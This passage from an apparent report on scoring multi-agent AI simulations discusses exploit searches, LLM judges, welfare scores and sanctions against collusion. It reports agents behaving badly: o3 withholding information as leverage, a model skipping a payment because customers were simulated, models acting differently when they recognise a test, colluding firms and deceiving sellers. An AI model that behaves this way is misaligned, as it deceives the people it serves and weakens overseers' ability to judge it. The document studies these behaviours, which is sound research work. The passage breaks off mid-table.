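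The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles both cases. The designer replaces the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and each agent's share of the harm is the average amount that its replacement removes. In the lake, the first replacement removes nothing and the second removes 12, so each factory's share is 6. In the cartel, the first replacement removes all the harm and the second removes nothing, so each shop's share is also half. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility for events such as a collision between two vehicles. With many agents there are too many orders to try, so the designer has to sample them.

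### Changing only the score

The replacement test measures harm but doesn't show whether the score caused it. To find out, the designer changes the score and keeps the economy and the agents the same. Suppose an agent starves its people when its score is its treasury alone. If it feeds them when each unit of welfare adds as much to the score as a unit of money, the original score was probably responsible. If it still starves them, even though feeding them would raise the second score by 6, it may have misunderstood the rules or be acting from habit.

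The designer has to retrain a reinforcement learner for this test, because its policy reflects the old score. With a language model, the designer usually has to reword the prompt, and wording alone can change behaviour, as Fish and colleagues showed in their pricing experiment. A sensible control is to reword the prompt without changing the score, then subtract the effect of the wording.

### Comparing counts with shuffled outcomes

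Some suspicious events are too rare or too complicated to rerun, but the designer can still check whether they happen more often than they would by chance. Suppose that in each of 20 games, one agent supplies stock to one of its three rivals, and exactly one of the three goes bankrupt. In 12 of the games, the bankrupt rival is the one that bought from the agent.

To estimate how many matches chance alone would produce, the designer keeps the record of who bought from whom, randomly reassigns the bankruptcy among the three rivals within each game, and counts the matches. Over thousands of shuffles, the average is close to 6.7 matches, and only about 1.3% of the shuffles produce 12 or more. Shuffling within each game matters because some games are harsher than others, and mixing them could create or hide a pattern. *House Rules* used this method for its count of steep climbs up the poker ratings.

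The test rules out luck but doesn't show the cause. The supplier may have ruined its customers by overcharging them, or only firms already close to bankruptcy may have been desperate enough to buy from a competitor. Replacing the supplier with one that charges a fair price would help show which explanation is right. The designer should also decide which event to count before looking at the logs, because someone who tests twenty kinds of event can expect one to pass a 5% threshold by chance.

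### Searching for exploits before release

All these tests start with an agent suspected of exploiting others. Before a simulation goes into use, a designer can produce such an agent by training an adversary, whose job is to find exploits, while keeping the other agents fixed. If the adversary scores much higher than an ordinary player, the designer examines what it does and applies the replacement test.

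An adversary's reward affects what it finds. An adversary that maximises its own score looks for strategies that other agents may also discover. One rewarded for everyone else's losses finds the most harmful strategies the interaction rules allow, including sabotage that doesn't raise the saboteur's score under the current scoring rule but might under another.

In a small enough game, the search for ways to exploit a policy can be complete. Softmax runs an online poker ladder for AI policies that includes two simplified games, one with only three cards. For these games it can calculate a policy's exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win from it, exactly. Softmax also has the players swap positions and replay the same shuffled deck, so that lucky cards cancel out. At tables of six, an audit looks for pairs of players who lose chips to each other more readily than to the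 rest. Softmax reports the audit's results but doesn't deduct points for them, which is cautious because the audit may flag innocent players.

Full-sized economies are far too large for an adversary to try every plan. The two-territory game has four plans for a single round but 1,048,576 for ten, before counting plans that react to the neighbour. The adversary has to search by learning instead, and its failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that none exists. Trial and error easily misses frauds that take many steps, so it makes sense to have a language model propose some as well.

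The adversary's skill also matters. *RuleSmith* (2026) balances the rules of a strategy game by having language models play it, and its results are somewhat encouraging. Human players beat the models in at least 80% of games, yet neither side of the game gained a detectable advantage when people replaced the models. But this is evidence about balance between two sides, which is easier to preserve than freedom from exploits, because one clever player can find an exploit that all the others missed.

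### Welfare, survival and inequality

Designers can also record everyone's welfare and survival throughout the run, which shows whether an agent's dependents are suffering or have died. A crime count alone would have missed the neglect in Emergence World's GPT-5-mini town.

Inequality is a useful warning sign of exploitation, but it isn't proof. In the three-firm market, the Gini coefficient of profits rises from 0 to 0.17 when the first firm dumps waste, and from 0 to 0.13 when it invents a cheaper process. The coefficient is also 0 in an economy where everybody starves equally. A sudden rise in inequality or a fall in survival is a good reason to run the replacement test, which can show who caused the change.

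### When incompetence looks like hostility

A measured harm may also come from an agent that was trying to help. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed almost every reason not to help. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task required four pieces of information, and other agents held most of them at first. Asking and sending were free, and the sender kept its copy. The prompt told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

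A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed and sending everything requested of it. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79% as many, Gemini-2.5-Flash 30% and o3 17%. Flash and o3 look similarly unhelpful when judged by how often they answered requests (66% and 60%).

Yadav and colleagues separated unwillingness from incompetence by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one test the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them, and in the other the system answered every request and the agents only had to ask and submit finished tasks. The figures are percentages of what the simple program achieved.

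| Model | Ordinary play | Requests automated (tests cooperation) | Answers automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Flash shared readily but was bad at asking for what it needed and finishing the work. o3 was good at both but did not share readily. Its private notes support this, as 39.3% of them contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one note, o3 wrote, "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip." When the researchers paid agents a bonus for sharing, equal to a tenth of a task's value, o3's output nearly tripled, while Flash's rose by less than 10%.

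The separation isn't perfect. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests, which doesn't suggest it was unwilling to share. Its output collapsed only when the system sent requests for every missing piece each round, so it may have struggled with the number of requests. Spelling out the best procedure also raised o3's output by 83%, although the instruction offered no new reward for helping.

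Unequal results and withholding can both be misleading signs of exploitation. GPT-4.1-mini had the most unequal results of the eight models tested, with a Gini coefficient of 0.44, but only 0.3% of its notes contained plans to withhold. Its ten agents completed about twelve tasks between them, so one or two extra tasks for an agent were enough to make the results very unequal. Withholding by o3 wasn't exploitation as defined here, because it harmed the others without raising o3's own payoff.

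Like a careless designer, other agents can mistake innocent behavior for sabotage. In a sabotage game described in AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to find the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent went along with the accusation and voted GPT-5 out, although it was innocent. Several older models also made blunders that could be mistaken for deliberate sabotage.

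### Logs and language-model judges

A program can check many facts in a log without judgement. It can compare the price an agent quoted with the price it had paid, or list the refunds the agent owed but never sent. Threats and offers to collude are harder to define, so researchers often use a language model to identify them, as Agrawal and colleagues did in the double auctions, but such models can make large errors.

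Language model judges can raise many false alarms when the behavior they look for is rare. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested such judges on agents that carry out tasks on websites. In one set of tasks, GPT-4o caught every harmful side effect, but only 3.2% of the runs it flagged had one. The judges' detection rates suggest that the set contained three real side effects, in which case GPT-4o flagged more than ninety runs to find them. Judges are also poor at identifying the step that caused a failure, for which Shah cites a best result of about 14%.

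Errors like these can change a ranking. CrucibleBench put thirteen language models in a small text-based world and scored them on social tasks, such as gaining a character's trust. Two of its four scoring components relied heavily on a language-model judge. When the researchers removed those two, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third to ninth.

They also compared the judge with a second judge. The two agreed between 22% and 85% of the time, depending on the model being tested. The judges agreed in 50.3% of cases on whether a model had asked a question relevant to its goal. Random labelling with the same frequencies would have produced about 48% agreement, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.04, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

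The model that fell belonged to the same family as the judge, so the judge may have favoured it. Davisb135, the study's author, says in *Can a MUD evaluate LLMs?* that this isn't proof of bias and calls the work a proof of concept. Each model had only 50 runs, and the leading models' margins of error overlapped, so part of the fall could be noise. No human rated the conversations, so it's unclear which judge was more often right. Removing the judge from the final score also couldn't undo all of its influence, because its labels had helped decide how much the characters trusted each model during the game.

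Better judges may distort rankings less. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of agents on office work, found that capable judges kept strong systems near the top and weak ones near the bottom, and that ranks changed mostly in the middle. However, the judges used different scales, so scores from different judges shouldn't be combined in one ranking. A designer who depends on a judge can at least have people check a sample of its scores, publish their agreement with the judge separately for each model, and show the ranking with and without the judged parts.

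### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that knows it is in a test may behave differently outside it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a test can therefore overstate or understate how well a model would behave elsewhere. A model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real. Fable 5 seems to have done the latter when it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated.

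Even if an agent recognises that it is being tested, the replacement test still measures what happened in the simulation. If the agent dumps waste and its rivals lose 6, that loss occurred whatever the agent believed. But the designer can no longer predict the agent's behaviour elsewhere. The baseline run may also be flawed, because a scripted stand-in that never chats or bargains can look artificial, and the other agents may then change their behaviour for a reason unrelated to the suspect.

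*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which inserting or deleting thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of openly available models in 2026 and found small effects at most. The results may differ because the studies used different models and measured different behaviours. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Nayan and colleagues in which the ability to recognise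 a test and the tendency to act on it varied independently. How often a model mentions the test may therefore not show whether the test is affecting its behaviour.

A designer can run the same seeds with and without an obvious clue, such as a sentence saying that the economy is a game. Masumori and Ikegami made a similar comparison in their survival simulation, and GPT-4o attacked far less often with the clue. Such a large change shows that the original result depends on how the agent understands its situation. If nothing changes, the agent may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or it may have recognised the simulation both times.

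Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also try adjusting its internal activity so that it behaves during tests as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. Because they had trained this behaviour into the model, they knew what to expect once it was adjusted. A designer studying an unfamiliar agent would not know this and so could not check the result in the same way.

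## Repairing the score

If a different score stops an agent from harming others, the designer has found both the cause of the harm and a possible fix. But each repair deals with some harms and misses others, and most give the agent something new to exploit. The table shows, for seven scores in the two-territory game, how much a governor's score changes when it feeds its people and when it also dumps its waste. In both cases, its neighbour feeds its own people and doesn't dump.

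| Score | Change from feeding | Further change from dumping |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −4 | +2 |
| Lead over the neighbour's treasury | −4 | +5 |
| Treasury + 0.3 × welfare | −1 | +2 |
| Treasury + welfare | +6 | +2 |
| Treasury, or 0 if the people starve | +6 | +2 |
| Treasury × welfare | +60 | +20 |
| Both treasuries + the welfare of both populations | +6 | −1 |

### Adding a welfare term

At a weight of 1, feeding is worth 6, so the governor feeds its people. Dumping waste still gains 2, because it harms only the neighbour, whose welfare the score leaves out. Conquest raised a player's score in Welfare Diplomacy for the same reason. To stop the dumping, the designer has to include the neighbour in the score or change the rules, for example by charging for damage.

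Feeding raises the agent's score only if the weight w is above 0.4, as calculated earlier. A designer who first tries 0.3 will see the agent give no more food than at 0, and might wrongly conclude that it ignores welfare.

Agents can also game the measure of welfare. Suppose the designer counts meals served, and a watery soup that feeds nobody costs 1 unit and counts as a meal. The soup adds 10w − 1 to the score and real food adds 10w − 4, so the soup scores 3 points higher at any weight w. If inspections catch the soup with probability p and cancel that round's welfare points, real food scores higher on average when 10wp is greater than 3. At w = 1, inspectors have to catch more than 30% of the soup meals.

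Averaging welfare over citizens creates another loophole. If half the citizens have a welfare of 10 and half have 0, the average is 5, and the governor can raise it to 10 by expelling the half with 0. Scoring total welfare instead removes that incentive but favours large, poor populations, since 100 people with a welfare of 2 each outscore 10 people with 10 each.

### Floors and products

A designer who can't decide what welfare is worth in money can set a minimum level of welfare and give a score of 0 to any governor whose people fall below it. In the two-territory game, a governor who starves the people then scores 0, and one who feeds them scores at least 3, even if the neighbour dumps. But the governor gains nothing by raising welfare above the minimum. If half rations cost 2 units and give 5 units of welfare, a minimum of 5 leads the governor to serve half rations and keep the other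 2 units.

An agent that can't reach the floor also has no reason to get close to it. If the designer applies the floor in every round, one missed meal wipes out the score for the entire run. A rival scored on how far ahead it is would then have a strong motive to cause that missed meal.

Multiplying treasury by welfare avoids the problem with half rations, which score 8 × 5 = 40 against 6 × 10 = 60 for full ones. It also needs no weight, since doubling the welfare scale doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. However, how much a governor would pay for the same improvement depends on how rich the territory is. To raise welfare from 9 to 10, a governor with 100 units of money would pay up to 10, while one with 10 would pay only 1. And if the simulation allows debt and negative welfare, a treasury of −3 and a welfare of −10 multiply to 30, half the score of a well-run territory.

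### Absolute results and group totals

Scoring a governor by its treasury instead of its lead over rivals removes the motive for sabotage that only hurts a rival. It would also remove the rank-based reward studied in *House Rules*. Governors still have motives to collude and to pass on costs.

Absolute results can also reflect luck. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) ran a betting market in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 received identical information. The copies should have ended with equal wealth, but did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. Agents tended to bet everything they had, so a single unlucky difference could ruin one copy permanently. The designer would need many runs to tell skill from luck in such a market.

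Scoring both governors by the combined money and welfare of the two territories makes dumping unattractive, because it adds 2 to the score and subtracts 3. But a group score leaves out everyone outside the group. For example, if the two drinks shops were scored by their joint profit, they would fix their prices at $3.00.

A group score also gives an idle agent the same credit as a hard-working one. If 100 well-run territories each contribute 6 units of money and 10 of welfare, the total is 1,600. One governor's decision to feed its people changes that total by 6, or less than 0.4%, and random variation may hide the effect from a learner. The designer can instead score each agent by the group's total minus what the total would have been with a baseline agent in its place. This score applies the replacement test from the previous section and requires an extra run for every agent.

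### Measuring the whole run

In an earlier example, a governor starved its people for nine rounds and fed them in the tenth, just before the only measurement of welfare. Measuring welfare in every round may fix this, depending on how the measurements are combined. The table uses the same assumptions as that example: a weight of 1, and hunger that lowers the next round's output by 3.

| Plan | Final treasury | Score with final welfare | Score with average welfare | Score with total welfare |
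|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed in every round | 60 | 70 | 70 | 160 |
| Starve for nine rounds, then feed | 69 | 79 | 70 | 79 |
| Starve in every round | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |

When the score uses average welfare, permanent starvation scores higher than feeding every round. The treasury accumulates over ten rounds but the average doesn't, so each round's meal counts for only a tenth as much as before. The designer can fix this by summing welfare across rounds instead of averaging it, or by multiplying the weight on welfare by ten.

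Even a score that totals welfare across all rounds can make a short disaster look minor. A famine in one round of ten removes only a tenth of the welfare points, although people may die in it. Scoring only the worst round would penalise that famine heavily, but after one famine the agent would have no reason to prevent a second of the same severity.

### Random endings

With a random ending, an agent can't plan for the last round. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. In the repeated game where feeding costs 4 units and saves 5 in the next round, a governor that maximises its treasury gains 5δ − 4 on average by feeding its people, so it feeds them whenever δ exceeds 0.8. At δ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and the governor feeds its people in every round, including the last.

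At δ = 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average and the governor never feeds anyone. If it knew the game would last exactly four rounds, it would feed its people in the first three. A random ending can therefore make a short game worse. The random ending also adds luck. At δ = 0.9, one game in ten ends after the first round and about one in eight lasts more than twenty, so competing agents should get games of the same lengths.

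In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared the two kinds of ending in a prisoner's dilemma. They gave six language models a version of an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had run with people and published in 2005. The figures are the percentages of cooperative choices.

| Average number of rounds | People, fixed ending | People, random ending | Models, fixed ending | Models, random ending |
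|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 16.2 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 38.4 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 37.6 | 24.0 | 37.8 |

People cooperated more as the chance of another round grew. The models cooperated twice as often under the random ending even in the first row, where the chance of another round was zero and the two games were identical, so they must have been reacting to the wording. Most of the difference came from Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. In the longest games, three of the other four models cooperated less when the ending was random.

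A designer should therefore try several wordings of the prompt before concluding that a random ending improves behaviour. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a suitable test. It keeps the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies how the prompt presents the agent's persona, the rules and the memory of earlier rounds, with 30 simulations for each version.

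Some models do respond to the chance of another round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used the payoffs of the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament, under which the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if that chance is at least one half. Gemini-2.5-Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves when the chance was 90%, in 77% when it was 75%, and in 2% when it was 25%. GPT-4o-mini still cooperated in 96% of its moves at 25%, and selection eliminated it. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, but Gemini's change is large and in the direction that theory predicts.

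### Unfamiliar partners

An agent may score well because it has learned the weaknesses of particular partners. Suppose some neighbours in the repeated game respond to each load of waste by dumping one load back. Dumping gains 2 against a passive neighbour, but against one that retaliates it gains 2 and then loses 3. If a share p of neighbours retaliate, the average gain is 2 − 3p, so dumping is worthwhile on average if fewer than two-thirds retaliate. An agent that recognises the passive neighbours can dump only on them. Testing the agent with varied, unfamiliar partners makes this selective dumping harder.

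*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest built on this idea. The contest used Concordia, a text simulation in which agents describe what they want to do and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which all ran on the same small model, Gemma 2. The teams wrote only the code that organised the model's memory and reasoning.

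Teams practised on public scenarios for two months. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 scenarios they had kept back, with different times, places and partners. The scenarios came from five basic settings:

- merchants haggling over fruit
- friends choosing a pub
- workers deciding whether to strike
- two villages negotiating a defensive alliance
- reality-show contestants playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma

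Each agent played in two modes. In resident mode, copies of the agent made up most of the population, and the organisers added a few agents of their own to see whether cooperation survived. In visitor mode, the agent joined a population made up mostly of other agents and had to adapt to their customs.

An agent's score was its own return, rescaled so that 0 was the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 the best. The organisers could treat this as a measure of cooperation because they had designed most scenarios so that agents did well only by finding mutual gains. The average score was 0.426 overall and close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

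Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents were particularly weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. In a simulated economy, an agent that can't discourage exploitation is likely to be exploited.

Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in practice than in the final test, which suggests that they had tuned the agents to the public scenarios, a problem the hidden scenarios were meant to expose. The low average is weaker evidence about current models, since Gemma 2 was small and sometimes produced irrelevant text. The contest also gives little evidence about restraint, because most scenarios rewarded cooperation. A designer worried about starvation needs to know what an agent does when it can gain by starving people.

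### Ratings that depend on the pool

Returns from different scenarios were hard to compare, so the organisers ranked the agents mainly by Elo, a rating system invented for chess. It gives each agent a number r and predicts that agent i will beat agent j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The ratings that best fit the results depend on which agents are in the pool, so a designer can raise an exploiter's rating by entering more of its victims. Suppose raiders always beat farmers, guards always beat raiders, and farmers always beat guards because guards spend too much on soldiers. In a pool of ten farmers, one raider and one guard, where everyone plays everyone else once, the raider wins ten of its eleven games and tops the ranking. If the pool has ten guards and one farmer instead, the raider wins only one game.

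Copies of one agent can also distort predictions about other agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, the Elo ratings imply that A has only a 63% chance of beating C.

Rankings shifted in the Concordia contest too. The agent with the highest Elo rating among all the entries came last when six finalists played one another, and the agent that had ranked fourth won. Only 24 Elo points had separated the two, which gave the higher-rated agent a 53% chance of beating the other, so noise may explain part of the reversal.

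Ratings also influence what developers build. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who kept releasing whichever model would get the highest Elo rating. The models increasingly specialised in the skills that appeared most often in the test questions. Similarly, a pool of test scenarios with many bargaining problems and few famines could produce agents that bargain well but govern badly.

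Nash averaging deals with copies by treating the evaluation as a game in which an imaginary opponent chooses the hardest mixture of rivals or tasks. Adding more farmers then makes no difference, and the raider, farmer and guard tie. But Lanctot and colleagues point out that the method needs comparable scores, may ignore most of the tasks, and can be very sensitive to which agents are included.

Liu and colleagues extend the approach to a three-player game in which one player chooses the question and the other two choose models. Equilibria are much harder to compute in such games, and there may be several, so the evaluator also needs a rule for picking one. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that the method can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of questions on ordinary hardware, but that scaling it further would be difficult.

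Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents. The evaluator then needs only their order and doesn't have to compare points from different tasks. However, no voting rule that always names a definite winner can guarantee both of these properties:

- An agent that beats every other agent head to head wins overall.
- If two separate sets of tasks produce the same winner, combining them doesn't change it.

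A method called maximal lotteries guarantees both by assigning probabilities to the leading agents when there is no clear winner. The choice of voting rule can change an agent's rank a lot. The eventual Concordia winner ranked second among all entries under one rule and eighth under another.

Voting also discards the size of each result. A governor that wins by 1 unit counts the same in the vote as one that starves its people to win by 5. Even a better rating system only combines the scores more fairly. If raiding raises the score in each game, the designer still has to repair that score.

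### Whether small changes have small effects

A designer might hope that each small increase in a welfare weight will make behaviour slightly better. Qian tested a mathematical model that assumes this smooth response. Qian pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment.

Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions. The reward rose steadily from zero at position 0 to a peak at position 12, then fell. A control bonus was available only at position 0, which represented the behaviour the designer wanted. Agents also earned a small bonus for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian tried nine combinations of reward and control bonus, with eight runs of each. The table shows the population's average distance from position 0.

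| Control bonus | Peak reward of 3 | Peak reward of 8.4 | Peak reward of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

Whenever the control bonus exceeded the peak reward, every agent chose position 0. Otherwise, most populations gathered at or near the peak. When the peak reward was only moderately larger than the bonus, populations under identical conditions could end up in opposite places: with a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven settled near the peak and one almost exactly at position 0.

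The mathematical model applies only if agents remain spread over many positions, and in all 72 runs they were too concentrated. Qian therefore formally concluded that the experiment could not answer the question, not that the mathematical model was false. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller language model had also failed to produce a suitable population.

Qian also suggests, based on exploratory runs, that changes to incentives either switch a population from one stable pattern to another or do nothing. Starting from a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, raising the bonus by 0.5 didn't bring the population to position 0, but lowering the reward setting by 0.5 did so in all eight runs. The two changes weren't comparable in size, however, because the first raised the bonus by 8% and the second cut the peak reward by 71%, to 2.4.

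An agent that moved only partway from the peak to position 0 lost some of the reward and gained none of the control bonus, so the payoffs favored either staying at the peak or moving all the way. Feeding in the two-territory game is also all-or-nothing, which is why nothing changes until the weight reaches 0.4.

With a different payoff, the best amount for a governor to spend on food can rise gradually with w, the weight on welfare. Suppose the governor can spend any amount x, up to 4 units, and its people's welfare is 5√x. The score is highest when x = 6.25w², up to the 4-unit limit. At w = 0.4 the governor spends 1 unit and welfare is 5, and at w = 0.8 it spends 4 units and welfare is 10.

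Qian's results give a designer good reason not to assume a smooth response, though they come from one model in a very simple economy and don't show that populations of language models always respond abruptly. A sensible approach is to test weights on both sides of the calculated threshold, run many seeds close to it, and choose a weight well above it. In the original two-territory game, a weight of 0.41 makes feeding worth only 0.1 units, so a small error in the agent's reasoning could leave its people hungry.

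## Changing the interaction rules and the agents

A designer can make the harmful act more expensive instead of repairing the score. As in the earlier calculation, a charge of 3 units for dumping waste in the two-territory game stops a governor scored by its treasury, but a governor scored by its lead still gains 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 by dumping. This assumes the money goes into a common fund that nobody can draw on.

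If the 3 units go to the neighbour instead, the neighbour is no worse off than it would be without the waste. The dumper's treasury and its lead both fall by 1, so either governor stops dumping.

The same comparison works for any weight λ on the rival's result. Without a charge, dumping raises the score by 2 + 3λ. A charge of c lowers it by c if the money goes to the fund, and by c(1 + λ) if it goes to the neighbour. To stop the dumping, the charge has to exceed these amounts:

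| Score | Charge paid to the fund | Charge paid to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury (λ = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Treasury minus half the neighbour's (λ = 0.5) | 3.5 | 2.33 |
| Lead (λ = 1) | 5 | 2.5 |

With full compensation of 3 units, the dumper loses 1 point at every λ, because nobody else's treasury changes. Full compensation is therefore useful when the designer doesn't know how much weight an agent gives to its rivals' results, as with a language model that is shown a leaderboard.

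If the designer divides the fund equally between the territories at the end of the round, the dumper gets 1.5 units back. Dumping then gains 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 units, so even the governor scored by its treasury starts dumping again.

Compensation gives neighbours a new reason to report waste falsely, since a neighbour that does so receives 3 units. If the neighbour is scored on its lead over the accused governor, the false report is worth 6, because the governor also loses 3. A designer therefore has to test a rule together with the score, because a charge that works under one score may fail under another.

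### Warrants that pay the buyer

Lei and colleagues tested a form of compensation in their online market, where sellers can lie about quality. The platform sets the prices. A seller earns $4 on a high-quality item, $1 on a low-quality item it describes honestly, and $6 on a low-quality item it advertises as high quality. The deceived buyer loses $4.

In one version of the market, buyers could protect themselves only by reading and leaving ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit they forfeited if the advertised quality was false. The deposit was $8 for an item advertised as high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the claim was false. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss and the buyer's $4 loss into a $3 gain.

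If a share p of deceived buyers challenge, a false warranted listing earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale when p exceeds one quarter. But warrants are optional, so a seller can leave one off and still lie about the item. The rule therefore works only if buyers are wary of items without warrants.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and each version of the market ran five times. Buyers bought an average of 45.8 falsely advertised items per run with ratings alone, and 14.0 with warrants. Total sales rose from 357 to 462, so the fraudulent share fell from about 13% to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

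Lei and colleagues also asked sellers about their plans before they acted. In the market with ratings alone, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating no longer matters, and 63% planned to shed a bad reputation by re-entering the market. These answers are weaker evidence than the sales, partly because the questions may have suggested these plans. Low-quality goods were most common in the first round, not at the end, although that count includes goods that sellers described honestly.

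In a further test, the researchers sent sellers messages about rising fees, debts or a price war. With warrants, fraudulent sales averaged 0 under the fee messages and 1 under the debt messages, but 8 under the price-war messages, close to the 9.8 without warrants. The platform fixed all prices, so no price war could take place and the profit from an honest sale never changed. The sellers were therefore responding to the messages themselves, rather than to the lower profit from honest trade that Lei and colleagues suggest as an explanation.

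The test also can't show how much pressure increases fraud. Markets with ratings alone had fewer than 10 fraudulent sales under every kind of pressure, compared with 45.8 in the original experiment. Sellers in the pressure test could message one another, which may explain the difference.

### Published sanctions against collusion

A buyer who receives a bad product knows that the seller lied, but customers of a cartel may never find out what they would have paid under competition. Enforcing a rule against collusion therefore requires another way to detect it.

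In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with two firms and two products. Each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as output rose. The firms could not exchange messages, but they could see each other's past output and profits. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product.

The researchers compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the firms tried to maximise profit. Under the second, their prompts also contained a ban on collusion. Under the third, a program checked for signs of market division, such as one firm dominating a product, and applied a published schedule of sanctions. The sanctions started with a warning, followed by fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and then temporary suspension from the market. Firms that returned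 to competition could earn credits to reduce their fines. Each round's prompt included the firms' current standing and how to restore it.

For such sanctions to deter a firm that cares only about profit, it is enough that

pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion in each round, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and S is the expected cost of the sanction. If collusion earns a firm an extra 100 and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the sanction has to cost at least 400.

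The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market compared with the Nash equilibrium. They ran each set of rules 90 times, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including pairs of the same model.

| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion (level 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
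| Runs at level 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions reduced the average level of collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. Under the ban, collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 between two Grok firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 between two GPT-5 Mini firms.

The threat of sanctions wasn't enough by itself. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs needed no enforcement. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the information that came with them, since firms under the written ban received a fixed text while firms facing sanctions got an update every round. A version with the same updates but no fines would show how much difference the fines made.

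A more serious problem is that the program checked for much the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure collusion. Firms could avoid those signs and still keep prices high by each making a little less of both products. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. The 16% fall in profit suggests the firms competed more, but the fines account for part of the fall. Measuring what customers gained would be a better test.

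### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Sanctions of this kind require someone to design a detector and a schedule of fines. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four arrangements that leave more of the work to the agents:

- With repetition, the same players may meet again. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, and players can see what happened in the last three.
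- With reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record.
- With mediation, a player can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan is public. The mediator might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
- With contracts, players agree beforehand on payments to one another for particular actions.

Six language models, told to maximise their own points, played four simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. For mediation and contracts, each player proposed a plan and the group voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates fully.

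| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
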